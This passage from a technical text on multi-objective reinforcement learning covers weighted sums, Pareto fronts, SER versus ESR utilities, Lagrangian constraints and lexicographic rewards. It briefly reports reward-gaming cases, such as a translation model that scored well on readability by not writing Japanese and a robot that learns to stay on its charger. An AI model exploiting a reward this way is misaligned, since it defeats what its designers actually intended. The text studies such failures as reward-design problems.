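Expectations and derivatives are linear, so both can be taken one component at a time:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w\cdot\mathbf r_t\Big]=w\cdot\mathbf J(\theta),\qquad \nabla_\theta\big(w\cdot\mathbf J(\theta)\big)=\sum_k w_k\nabla_\theta J_k(\theta).$$

The delivery robot described earlier earned (3, 0), (4, −2) and (1, 0) for progress and safety. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, its three step rewards become 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 3. Weighting its total return of (8, −2) also gives 3. The update is therefore the same whether a designer weights the rewards, the returns or the gradients of the separate objectives.

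Weighting the rewards takes the least computation of these options, and an ordinary algorithm can train on the sum without changes. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies that train language models on several objectives combine them at the reward stage, and combining gradients instead takes one backward pass through the network per objective. These options are no longer equivalent if the algorithm also normalises the rewards, as GRPO does, because dividing a sum by its standard deviation differs from dividing each component by its own.

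Linear scalarisation also comes with a guarantee. Since positive weights respect Pareto dominance, a policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Replacing $r$ with $\sum_k w_kr_k$ in the formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\prod_k e^{w_kr_k(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each reward contributes one factor, which raises or lowers the probability of a response independently of the other rewards. With two rewards, each weighted 0.5, and $\beta=0.5$, the factors are $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$.

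| Response | Reference probability | Rewards | Factors | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful but harmful | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 2.72 × 1 | 0.37 |
| Harmless but unhelpful | 0.3 | (0, 1) | 1 × 2.72 | 0.22 |
| Helpful and harmless | 0.2 | (1, 1) | 2.72 × 2.72 | 0.40 |

The product favours responses that do well on both rewards, but a low score on one reward doesn't rule a response out. A response with rewards of (2, 0) would get the same combined factor as one with (1, 1), because in a weighted sum a high score on one component can always make up for a low score on another.

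Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, express the same optimum in terms of separately trained policies. If $\pi_k$ is the exact optimum for reward $k$ alone, with the same $\beta$, and the weights sum to 1, then $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\prod_k\pi_k^{w_k}$, a weighted geometric mean of the policies, which they call a *product of experts*. This relation is only approximate for real policies because they have limited capacity and are imperfectly trained.

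The weights appear in the formula only in the ratios $w_k/\beta$, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$ and lets the policy move further from the reference. Without the penalty, doubling every weight would leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### Outcomes that no weights select

Suppose only three policies are available, with expected returns A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. Their weighted sums depend on the weight $w$ of the first objective.

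| $w$ | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | B |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | A |

The larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$ is always at least 5, so C never has the highest weighted sum. A Pareto-optimal point is *supported* if it is best under at least one set of non-negative weights, so C is *unsupported*. If C were (6, 6), it would be the best policy for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

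On a graph with one objective on each axis, outcomes with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards as far as possible while it still touches an available point. C lies below the line from A to B, so the moved line always reaches A or B after passing C.

A designer could still reasonably want C. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company that can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though no prices for the two minerals would make it the most profitable.

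The standard reply is that a policy can toss a coin to choose between A and B in each episode. Its expected return is then (5, 5), which dominates C. Alternating between options can have the same effect. The survey adapts a 1982 example by D. J. White in which an agent repeatedly chooses between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing (1, 1) returns (10, 10), while alternating between the other two returns about (15.8, 14.2). C was Pareto-optimal only because the original example excluded such combinations.

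### Convexity and CAPQL

The coin toss requires a policy that remembers the result for the rest of the episode. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead train *stationary* policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Averaging the action probabilities of A and B in every state doesn't generally average their returns, because the new policy visits different states.

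Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the expected returns of stochastic stationary policies form a *convex* set when there are finitely many states and actions and rewards are discounted. This means that a single stationary policy can achieve any weighted average of two other policies' expected returns. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set might not be convex, and that weights therefore couldn't reach the whole front.

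Lu, Herman and Yu acknowledge that the result also follows from older work on constrained problems. That argument uses the *occupancy* $\mu(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$:

1. The expected return on objective $k$ is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)$, so averaging two occupancies averages the returns on every objective.
2. The possible occupancies are the non-negative solutions of a set of linear equations, which balance the time spent in each state against the rate of arrivals. The average of two solutions is another solution.
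3. Dividing $\mu(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the action probabilities of a stationary policy with that occupancy.

A convex set has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal point is best under some set of weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) adds that the set is a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for long-run average costs, each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. With $K$ objectives, mixing at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough to reach any point on the front.

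Linear scalarisation can still perform badly in practice because of the front's flat faces. Every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights, but often no choice makes it the only optimum. For example, if the agent can mix A and B freely, the front is the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10). At $w=0.5$ every mixture has a weighted sum of 5, so nothing directs training towards (5, 5). At any other weight the optimum is a corner. Lu, Herman and Yu conclude that almost all weights select corners, and that most algorithms favour deterministic policies anyway.

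Their algorithm, *concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning* (CAPQL), adds a bonus to every component of the reward. The bonus is $\alpha$ times the *entropy* of the policy's action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. This curves the flat faces outwards, so that each set of weights has one optimum, which moves smoothly as the weights change. For a single choice between A and B, the best probability of choosing A is

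$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{10\,(2w-1)}{\alpha}\right).$$

| $w$ | No bonus | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any probability | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 98% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 100% | Nearly 100% | 88% |

A larger bonus makes the trade-off easier to control but distorts the goal. At $\alpha=5$, the agent still chooses B 12% of the time when B's objective has zero weight.

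Lu, Herman and Yu tested CAPQL on four simulated robots. It earned higher weighted returns than earlier methods based on weighted sums, and its results varied much less between runs than those of the closest competitor. On one robot, performance fell when they made $\alpha$ too large. The test weights all lay within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, and the score was the weighted return. The experiments therefore show that CAPQL maximises weighted sums well when the weights are moderate, but they do not measure how much of the front it covers.

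The KL penalty used with language models has a similar effect. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that it gives each weight a single optimum, so changing the weights traces out the whole front of the penalised objectives. But evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced trade-offs. In the $\alpha=1$ column above, raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the probability of A by 38 percentage points, and raising it from 0.6 to 1 moves it by only 12. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for one-step problems, the speed of this movement is proportional to the variance of $r_1-r_2$ under the current optimum, times a factor that depends on $w$, divided by $\beta$. SURF estimates the speed and chooses weights that even out the gaps between trade-offs. In an experiment that trained a small language model to write summaries that were both good and faithful, SURF reduced the relative variation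 in the gaps from 0.65 to 0.30.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, still argue that fixed weights miss parts of the front when training language models, because the objectives are non-convex in the network's parameters. The convexity theorem applies to the set of all stochastic policies, and a network of limited size can represent only some of them, so its front could have dents that fixed weights miss. But non-convexity in the parameters doesn't imply dents, and may only make the optimum harder to find.

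Their experiments don't settle the matter. One of their two methods keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the whole weighted sum by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger after the model has extended the front. Scaling the whole sum can't find points that a weighted sum misses, and GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel the factor. The other method changes the weights during training and found better fronts than three fixed settings did. Faster learning could also explain that result, since the authors observed that some objectives stop improving much earlier than others.

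### When each episode matters

The coin toss improves on C only if the designer cares about averages. Suppose A is a chatbot that answers every request, including dangerous ones, and B is a chatbot that refuses everything. Choosing between them at random gives an average of (5, 5), but each user gets either (10, 0) or (0, 10). A designer who judges each conversation by its lower score would give the coin toss 0 every time and C 4 every time. A designer who averages each score first and then takes the lower average would prefer the coin toss, by 5 to 4. Researchers call the first approach *expected scalarised return* (ESR) and the second *scalarised expected return* (SER).

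In the survey's medical example, it may be wrong to decide a patient's treatment by flipping a coin, even if the results are good on average. If only deterministic policies are acceptable, the set of achievable returns can have dents again, and a policy like C can be the best compromise available.

A weighted sum can't express a preference for balanced rewards within each episode, because it gives an equal chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) the same score as a guaranteed (5, 5). Preferring the guarantee requires a non-linear function of each episode's vector return.

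### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio $w_1/w_2$ is an exchange rate, the number of units of objective 2 worth one unit of objective 1. In the mining example, the weights are proportional to the minerals' prices per kilo. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for helpfulness and harmlessness mean that one extra point of helpfulness justifies losing up to three points of harmlessness.

This is different from saying that helpfulness is three times as important. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, warn that a policy trained with these weights may not behave as a user who holds that view intends. Its behaviour depends on which trade-offs are available. If the only choices are A and B, every $w$ above 0.5 selects A, so weights of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same behaviour.

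An exchange rate also depends on the units. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vacuuming robot whose rewards might count square feet cleaned and kilowatt-hours used. Suppose each square foot earns 1 point and each kilowatt-hour loses 100. If a programmer switches from square feet to square metres without changing the weights, cleaning the same area earns about one eleventh as many points, while the penalty for energy stays the same.

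| Policy | Area cleaned | Energy | Score in square feet | Score in square metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean thoroughly | 100 sq ft (9.3 m²) | 0.2 kWh | 80 | −10.7 |
| Clean quickly | 80 sq ft (7.4 m²) | 0.1 kWh | 70 | −2.6 |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranking reverses, and the robot learns to stay on its charger. Multiplying a reward by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying its weight by $c$, so the area weight has effectively fallen by a factor of about 11, although the number in the configuration file is the same.

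Reward models can cause the same problem less visibly because their scores have no natural unit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices by annotators produce larger gaps between scores. Replacing a reward model with one trained on more consistent annotators can therefore give its objective more influence, even if both models rank all responses in the same order.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate this influence for GRPO. When the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

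$$\frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$. (Their version has equal weights.) With equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the reward with the larger spread almost entirely determines which responses training reinforces. In one of their translation experiments, a model trained for accuracy and readable Japanese learned to score well on readability by not writing in Japanese at all. Spread isn't the only obstacle, since *GDPO* (2026) reports that weights can also fail to set priorities when one objective is much easier than the others.

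Whether a large spread is a fault depends on what the units mean. If the rewards are amounts of money, the component that varies most should have the most influence, because it accounts for the largest gains and losses. If the units are arbitrary, each component's influence is arbitrary too. Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward within its group before adding them, which makes the result independent of the units. Each weight then applies to one standard deviation of its reward, and the size of a standard deviation changes during training. When the share of responses that pass rises from 50% to 99%, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. The difference between passing and failing then counts about five times as much relative to any reward whose spread stays the same.

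Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid weighting the rewards. For each objective $k$, their algorithm computes an improved policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{Q_k/\eta_k}$, choosing $\eta_k$ to keep the KL divergence from the old policy within a limit $\epsilon_k$. It then trains one network to imitate all the improved policies. Doubling a reward doubles both $Q_k$ and $\eta_k$, so the improved policy stays the same. The designer sets preferences through the limits, and a larger $\epsilon_k$ gives objective $k$ more influence on each update. But the designer cannot directly enter a known exchange rate between objectives, such as the price of electricity.

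## Non-linear ways of combining rewards

Weighted sums can miss balanced outcomes. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving taxi that has time for three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each before it must recharge. The returns are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). No weights give (1, 1) the highest weighted sum, but multiplying the two returns selects it, because its product is 1 and the other products are 0.

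Non-linear functions like this product can express many preferences that a weighted sum can't, but they complicate training. The result depends on whether the function is applied to rewards averaged over episodes or to each episode's rewards separately, and the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already received.

### Functions that favour balance

| Function | Formula | Typical use |
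|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_k R_k$ | Protecting the worst-off person or objective |
| Chebyshev distance (to be minimised) | $\max_k \lambda_k(z_k-R_k)$ | Choosing a point on the Pareto front; $z_k$ is the best achievable value of objective $k$ |
| Threshold | $R_1-\max(0,\,D-c)^3$ | Allowing damage $D$ up to a budget $c$, then penalising it steeply |
| Product | $\prod_k R_k$ | Balancing objectives without ignoring their total |
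| $\alpha$-fair welfare | $\sum_k R_k^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ | Sharing network capacity between users |

The product is also known as Nash social welfare, and is often written as its logarithm or its $d$-th root. In the last row, a larger $\alpha$ means a stronger preference for balance. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is a plain sum. At $\alpha=1$ it is replaced by the sum of logarithms, which gives the same ranking as the product. As $\alpha$ grows, the ranking approaches that of the minimum.

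These functions can disagree about the same three policies. Here all the weights are 1, and the best achievable values are 10 and 5.

| Returns | Sum | Product | Minimum | Chebyshev distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | **11** | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| (7, 3) | 10 | **21** | 3 | **3** |
| (4, 5) | 9 | 20 | **4** | 6 |

The Chebyshev distance gives a designer better control over the trade-off than a weighted sum. If an agent can freely mix two policies with returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), maximizing almost any weighted sum yields one of the two unmixed policies. With Chebyshev weights of $w$ and $1-w$, the distance is smallest when the weighted shortfalls from 10 are equal, which happens at returns of $(10w,\,10(1-w))$, so $w = 0.7$ gives (7, 3).

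The maximum in the formula is a problem for gradient methods, because only the objective with the largest weighted shortfall affects the update, and which objective that is can change abruptly. According to Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, this kind of function often makes gradients noisy and training unstable. A common remedy is the *smooth Chebyshev* function,

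$$\mu\log\sum_k\exp\!\big(\lambda_k(z_k-J_k)/\mu\big),$$

which approaches the maximum as $\mu$ approaches zero. Murillo-González and colleagues adjust the smoothness during training, making the function sharper when the objectives' gradients agree and smoother when they conflict.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that adds a small constant to each $z_k$. It proves that, with finitely many states and actions, every Pareto-optimal policy that meets the paper's safety constraints minimises this version for some positive weights. For any positive weights, all the minimising policies have the same returns. The best achievable values $z_k$ are usually unknown. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for resource allocation, estimates them with a reference point that moves during training. Of the functions it compares, the smooth Chebyshev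 function was the most robust on fronts with pronounced dents.

### Averages or single episodes

The previous section distinguished scoring average returns (SER) from scoring each episode (ESR). If $\mathbf R$ is the vector return of one episode and $u$ the utility function, the two objectives are

$$\text{SER: } u\big(\mathbb E[\mathbf R]\big),\qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf R)\big].$$

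ESR and SER are equal if $u$ is linear. If $u$ is *concave*, so that each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, ESR is never higher than SER.

In the earlier chatbot example, where the utility was the lower score, ESR and SER favoured different policies. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can also favour different policies when the utility is the logarithm of the product of the returns. In its example, ESR favours an action with balanced returns, while SER favours a random choice between two actions with unbalanced returns.

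SER fits when the benefit comes from many runs together. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. ESR fits when each run matters on its own, as for a patient who will undergo a treatment only once. Either can suit the same task, depending on the circumstances. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a commute, where SER is suitable if a flexible employer lets early days make up for late ones, but ESR is the right choice if the employer fines every late arrival.

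A third option is to apply $u$ to the reward vector at every step and add up the results. This suits immediate effects, such as injuries in a car crash, where one hard impact does much more harm than several light ones.

Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can need more than one of these timescales. In their example, three employees share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. In the model, harm from daily exposure rises steeply around a dose of 25, and harm from monthly exposure around 400. The most skilled employee receives about 17.5 a day on the worst task, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 over 30 days. Giving the task to the next most skilled employee spreads the monthly dose but exposes that person to 28 a day. Kim and colleagues offer a partial solution with objectives of the form $G(\mathbb E[F(\mathbf R)])$, where $F$ applies to each episode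 and $G$ to the averages.

### The gradient under SER

SER maximises $u(\mathbf J)$, where $\mathbf J=\mathbb E[\mathbf R]$. As shown earlier, the chain rule turns the gradient of such a utility into a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, with the slopes of $u$ at the current averages as the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta u(\mathbf J)=\sum_k\frac{\partial u}{\partial J_k}\nabla_\theta J_k
=\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_k\frac{\partial u}{\partial J_k}R_k(\tau)\Big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

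If the current averages are 8 and 2, the slopes are as follows.

| Utility | Slope for the first objective | Slope for the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\alpha$-fair, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.35 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 |
| $\alpha$-fair, $\alpha=2$ | 0.016 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | – |

As the second objective improves, its weight falls relative to the first's. With the sum of logarithms, the ratio of the two weights drops from 4 to 1.5 if the averages become 6 and 4. These changing weights can hold a policy at a compromise that fixed weights leave undetermined. When an agent mixes (10, 0) and (0, 10), drifting towards either one raises the weight of the neglected objective, which pushes the policy back towards (5, 5).

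The slopes depend on averages that are estimated during training, which introduces a bias. Suppose an objective's true average is 2, so the slope of its logarithm is 0.5. If a small batch of episodes gives an estimate of 1 or 3 with equal probability, the estimate is right on average, but the average estimated slope is $(1+\tfrac13)/2=0.67$.

Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, proved that a policy gradient method with a biased estimator still comes within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, using a number of episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to about $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many episodes instead of 16. Their estimator usually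 runs a few episodes and occasionally a large batch, which it weights more heavily. This gives the estimate the low bias of a large batch with far fewer episodes on average. They also show that if $u$ is smooth enough, the largest part of the bias cancels and plain averages achieve the same rate.

### The gradient under ESR

The ESR gradient comes from the derivation of the ordinary policy gradient. That derivation needs only one number per trajectory, so $u(\mathbf R(\tau))$ can take the place of the scalar return:

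$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[u(\mathbf R)\big]=\mathbb E\Big[u\big(\mathbf R(\tau)\big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The slopes of $u$ don't appear, so $u$ can have kinks or jumps, as the minimum and many threshold rules do. There is also no average inside $u$ to estimate, so the bias described above doesn't arise.

The usual shortcut of ignoring rewards that came before an action no longer works. Suppose the utility is the product of two returns and an agent must choose between future returns of (1, 1) and (10, 0). Judged by future returns alone, (1, 1) is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), as in an example from Peng and colleagues, the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is better. The Bellman equation also fails because it values future rewards separately from past ones. *Risk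 Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes an algorithm, *Expected Utility Policy Gradient*, that therefore adds past and future rewards together before applying $u$.

ESR is simple in the common case where a language model receives one reward vector for a whole response. No rewards come before the response, so ESR means applying $u$ to the vector and training on the resulting number as usual. For example, $u$ could add a bonus for brevity only when the answer is correct. SER would instead apply $u$ to scores averaged across prompts, so harmless answers to some prompts could make up for harmful answers to others.

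Under ESR, two choices of $u$ that rank individual responses identically can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy gives responses whose rewards multiply to 1 or 25 with equal probability, and another always gives responses whose rewards multiply to 9. If $u$ is the product, the first policy is better because it averages 13. If $u$ is the logarithm of the product, the second is better, because the average of $\log 1$ and $\log 25$ is $\log 5$, which is less than $\log 9$.

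The shape of the combining function also affects how much a policy can learn. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing impaired speech, rewards both coverage of certain anchors, $g$, and phonetic compatibility, $R$. If the reward were the product $gR$, its slope with respect to $g$ would be $R$, so a model with poor compatibility would gain little reward by improving its coverage. AP-GRPO instead uses $\log g+R$, whose slope with respect to $g$ is $1/g$ regardless of $R$. The logarithm falls without limit as $g$ approaches zero, so in practice it needs a floor.

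### Remembering past rewards

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows what an agent loses if it can't account for past rewards. The task has two steps. In the first, the agent receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, whatever it does. In the second, it chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The utility is the smaller of the two totals, and the agent maximises ESR.

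| First reward | Agent chooses (4, 0) | Agent chooses (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | Total (8, 0), utility 0 | Total (4, 4), utility 4 |
| (0, 4) | Total (4, 4), utility 4 | Total (0, 8), utility 0 |

An agent that remembers its first reward chooses the opposite one and earns a utility of 4 in every episode. The environment's state is the same after either first reward, so an agent that sees only this state doesn't know which reward it received. If it chooses (0, 4) with probability $p$, its average utility is $\tfrac12(4p)+\tfrac12\cdot4(1-p)=2$ for every $p$, so randomising doesn't help. Under SER, however, this agent could choose either reward with equal probability, achieve average totals of (4, 4) and earn a utility of 4.

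The standard solution is an *augmented state*, which includes the rewards accumulated so far. When episodes have a fixed length, the agent may also need to know how much time is left. Kim and colleagues then reward each step with the resulting change in utility, as in the earlier square-root example. This lets ordinary single-objective algorithms maximise ESR. In Vamplew and Foale's task, the first step earns 0 and the second earns 4 or 0.

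Augmented states are expensive because the running total can take so many values. Peng and colleagues' planning algorithm, *Reward-Aware Value Iteration* (RAVI), limits the number by rounding each component down to a multiple of $\alpha$. It then works backwards from the last step, computing the best action for every combination of state, rounded total and remaining time. For $d$ objectives and $T$ steps, its running time is proportional to

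$$|\mathcal S|^2\,|\mathcal A|\,(T/\alpha)^d ,$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

Peng and colleagues prove that RAVI comes within any error $\epsilon$ of the best possible ESR if $\alpha$ is small enough. The proof assumes that the utility function is continuous, because rounding could otherwise change the utility greatly. It also assumes that an action in a given state always gives the same reward, although transitions may be random. RAVI needs a model of the environment, but a second algorithm learns one and has a similar guarantee. Each extra objective multiplies RAVI's computation by $T/\alpha$, which is 1,000 for 100 steps and $\alpha=0.1$, so the guarantee is practical only for a few objectives.

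In a simulated taxi task with five groups of passengers, RAVI achieved a geometric mean of 2.31 rides per group, compared with 1.18 for the best alternative and 0 for a weighted sum. But with two groups and the minimum as the utility, RAVI scored 3.00, while a simple method that switched between single-objective policies scored 4.07. The experiments used coarser rounding than the guarantee requires.

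### Rewards after deployment

An agent with a fixed policy and a scalar reward usually doesn't need the reward after training. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state still does, because it must keep updating its running total of rewards. This is easy in a video game, but researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle fluids may measure rewards with thermal cameras, motion capture and other equipment that isn't available where the robots will work.

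Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. They extend their example to show that the agent should also use these predictions during training. In the extended task, the agent can avoid the random first reward by taking another route, which always gives a total of (3, 3).

| Policy | Average utility with true rewards | Average utility with predicted rewards |
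|---|---|---|
| Random first reward, then choose the opposite | 4 | 2 |
| Alternative route | 3 | 3 |

The best prediction of the random reward is its average, (2, 2), from which the agent can't tell what it actually received. An agent trained on true rewards would take the random route and then choose wrongly half the time. It would also encounter a running total of (2, 2), which it never saw in training. An agent trained on predicted rewards would learn to take the alternative route and earn 3.

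The requirement does not apply if everything in the environment is deterministic or if rewards arrive only at the end of an episode, because the state then already contains enough information for the policy. A language model that receives one reward vector per response is an example of the second case, so it can use a non-linear utility without a reward model after deployment.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

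Designers often find it easier to state a limit than a utility function. To maximise an expected return $J_R$ with a limit $d$ on an expected cost $J_C$, the usual method introduces a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge0$ and forms

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

The policy takes steps that increase $\mathcal L$, and the multiplier follows the rule

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

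where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks when the policy is below it. As under SER, each policy update uses a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) combines this method with GRPO. Each cost is 1 if a trajectory breaks a rule and 0 if not, so a designer can set a limit as a rate, such as stepping on lava in at most 1% of episodes. Normalising after combining the scores already distorts fixed weights. With multipliers, raising one can also increase the standard deviation of the combined score, and dividing by it weakens the reward and every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each component first, as MO-GRPO does, and then apply the multipliers. They acknowledge that this no longer optimises the original $\mathcal L$ exactly,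 but in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, their approach kept policies closer to the limits without reducing task performance.

Training on a fixed weighted sum can fail even with the right multiplier. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls the opposite assumption the "scalarization fallacy". As an earlier example showed, a fixed penalty can at best make an agent indifferent when the solution is a random mixture. Suppose a robot earns 1 for walking and 0 for lying down, but walking breaks a height limit that it may break in only half of its episodes. It should always walk when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1 and always lie down when $\lambda$ is above 1. At exactly 1, both choices score the same, so it has no reason to walk half of the time.

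Updating the multiplier can then make the policy swing between the extremes. Moskovitz and colleagues observed this with a simulated walker under a height limit, which alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground within a single training run. Averaging results across several runs hid the problem. The standard theory guarantees only that the average behaviour over training approaches the solution, and averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't produce a policy with that average behaviour. *ReLOAD* reduces the swings by replacing each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. Both the policy and multiplier updates have to use this replacement, because changing only one can leave the swings in place.

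In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use the swings instead. They add the multipliers to the state, train a policy that responds to them, and keep updating them while the agent runs. The robot would then alternate between walking and lying down in the right proportion. Like an agent that tracks its accumulated rewards, it would have to keep measuring its costs after deployment.

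A constraint on an expected cost limits the average cost, not the cost of each episode, and ordinary Lagrangian training can exceed the average limit while it learns. Li and colleagues' method assumes the worst plausible costs when it chooses a policy, and they prove that with high probability it stays within the average limit throughout training. It needs to start from a policy known to be safe, such as a cautious rule-based driving controller. If no such policy is known, their extension allows some violations while it finds one, but the total violation doesn't grow with the length of training.

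### Strict priorities in practice

Lexicographic goals, which put one objective strictly before another, rarely let the lower objective matter unless training allows some tolerance. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the policies within $\epsilon_1$ of the best value for the most important objective, then, among these, those within $\epsilon_2$ of the best remaining value for the next, and so on. For example, if safety comes before speed and the tolerance for safety is 0.01, a faster policy that is safe in 98.5% of episodes can replace one that is safe in 99%. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) computes a separate policy gradient for each objective and derives one update direction from the gradients, their order and a set of thresholds. According to the paper, noise in the gradients may affect the method.

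It is simpler to build the priority into a scalar reward, but the formula needs care. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model with 4 billion parameters to write research proposals. A judge model checks each proposal against nine criteria, of which five are primary, such as feasibility and a sound method, and four are secondary, such as writing and length. If a proposal meets $P$ primary and $S$ secondary criteria, the published formula gives

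$$r=\begin{cases}P & \text{if } P\ge4,\\ P+S & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

As printed, the formula reverses the intended priority. Its stated purpose is to reward all progress early on, then stop secondary criteria from diluting the signal once a proposal meets nearly all the primary ones.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
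| 0 | 4 | 4 |

The highest possible reward, 7, goes to a proposal that fails two primary criteria. Meeting one more of them lowers the reward to 4, the same as for a proposal that meets none. Adding 4 to the reward for every proposal that meets at least four primary criteria would correct the order, since those proposals would then earn 8 or 9.

Even if the training code also contains the mistake, the effect may have been small. In the evaluation, the trained model's first drafts met an average of about 1.5 primary criteria and its revised drafts about 3.2, so most proposals were probably in the second case, where all nine criteria count equally. After revision, the trained model met more primary criteria than the original model, which averaged 2.7, but it followed the length limits less often (18% against 33%). *EvoIdeator* attributes the trained model's weaker results on length and innovation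 to the priority given to scientific rigour. The formula can't explain them that way, because it never favours primary criteria over secondary ones for proposals that meet fewer than four primary criteria.

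## Turning a reward distribution into one number

Suppose ten reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Eight give the first response a 2 and two give it a −2, while all ten give the second response a 1. The first response has the higher average, 1.2 against 1. But if the two low scores reflect a real fault in the first response, training should favour the second.

The *effective reward* is the single number that replaces a reward distribution in training. Any scalar algorithm can train on it, so the choice between these two responses depends on the rule that computes this number.

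### Rules for combining the scores

The simplest rules use the mean $\mu$, the variance $\sigma^2$ or the low end of the distribution. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), for example, averages the worst scores, up to a chosen share of the distribution. The unanimous response gets 1 under every rule in this table.

| Rule | Contested response | Higher-ranked response |
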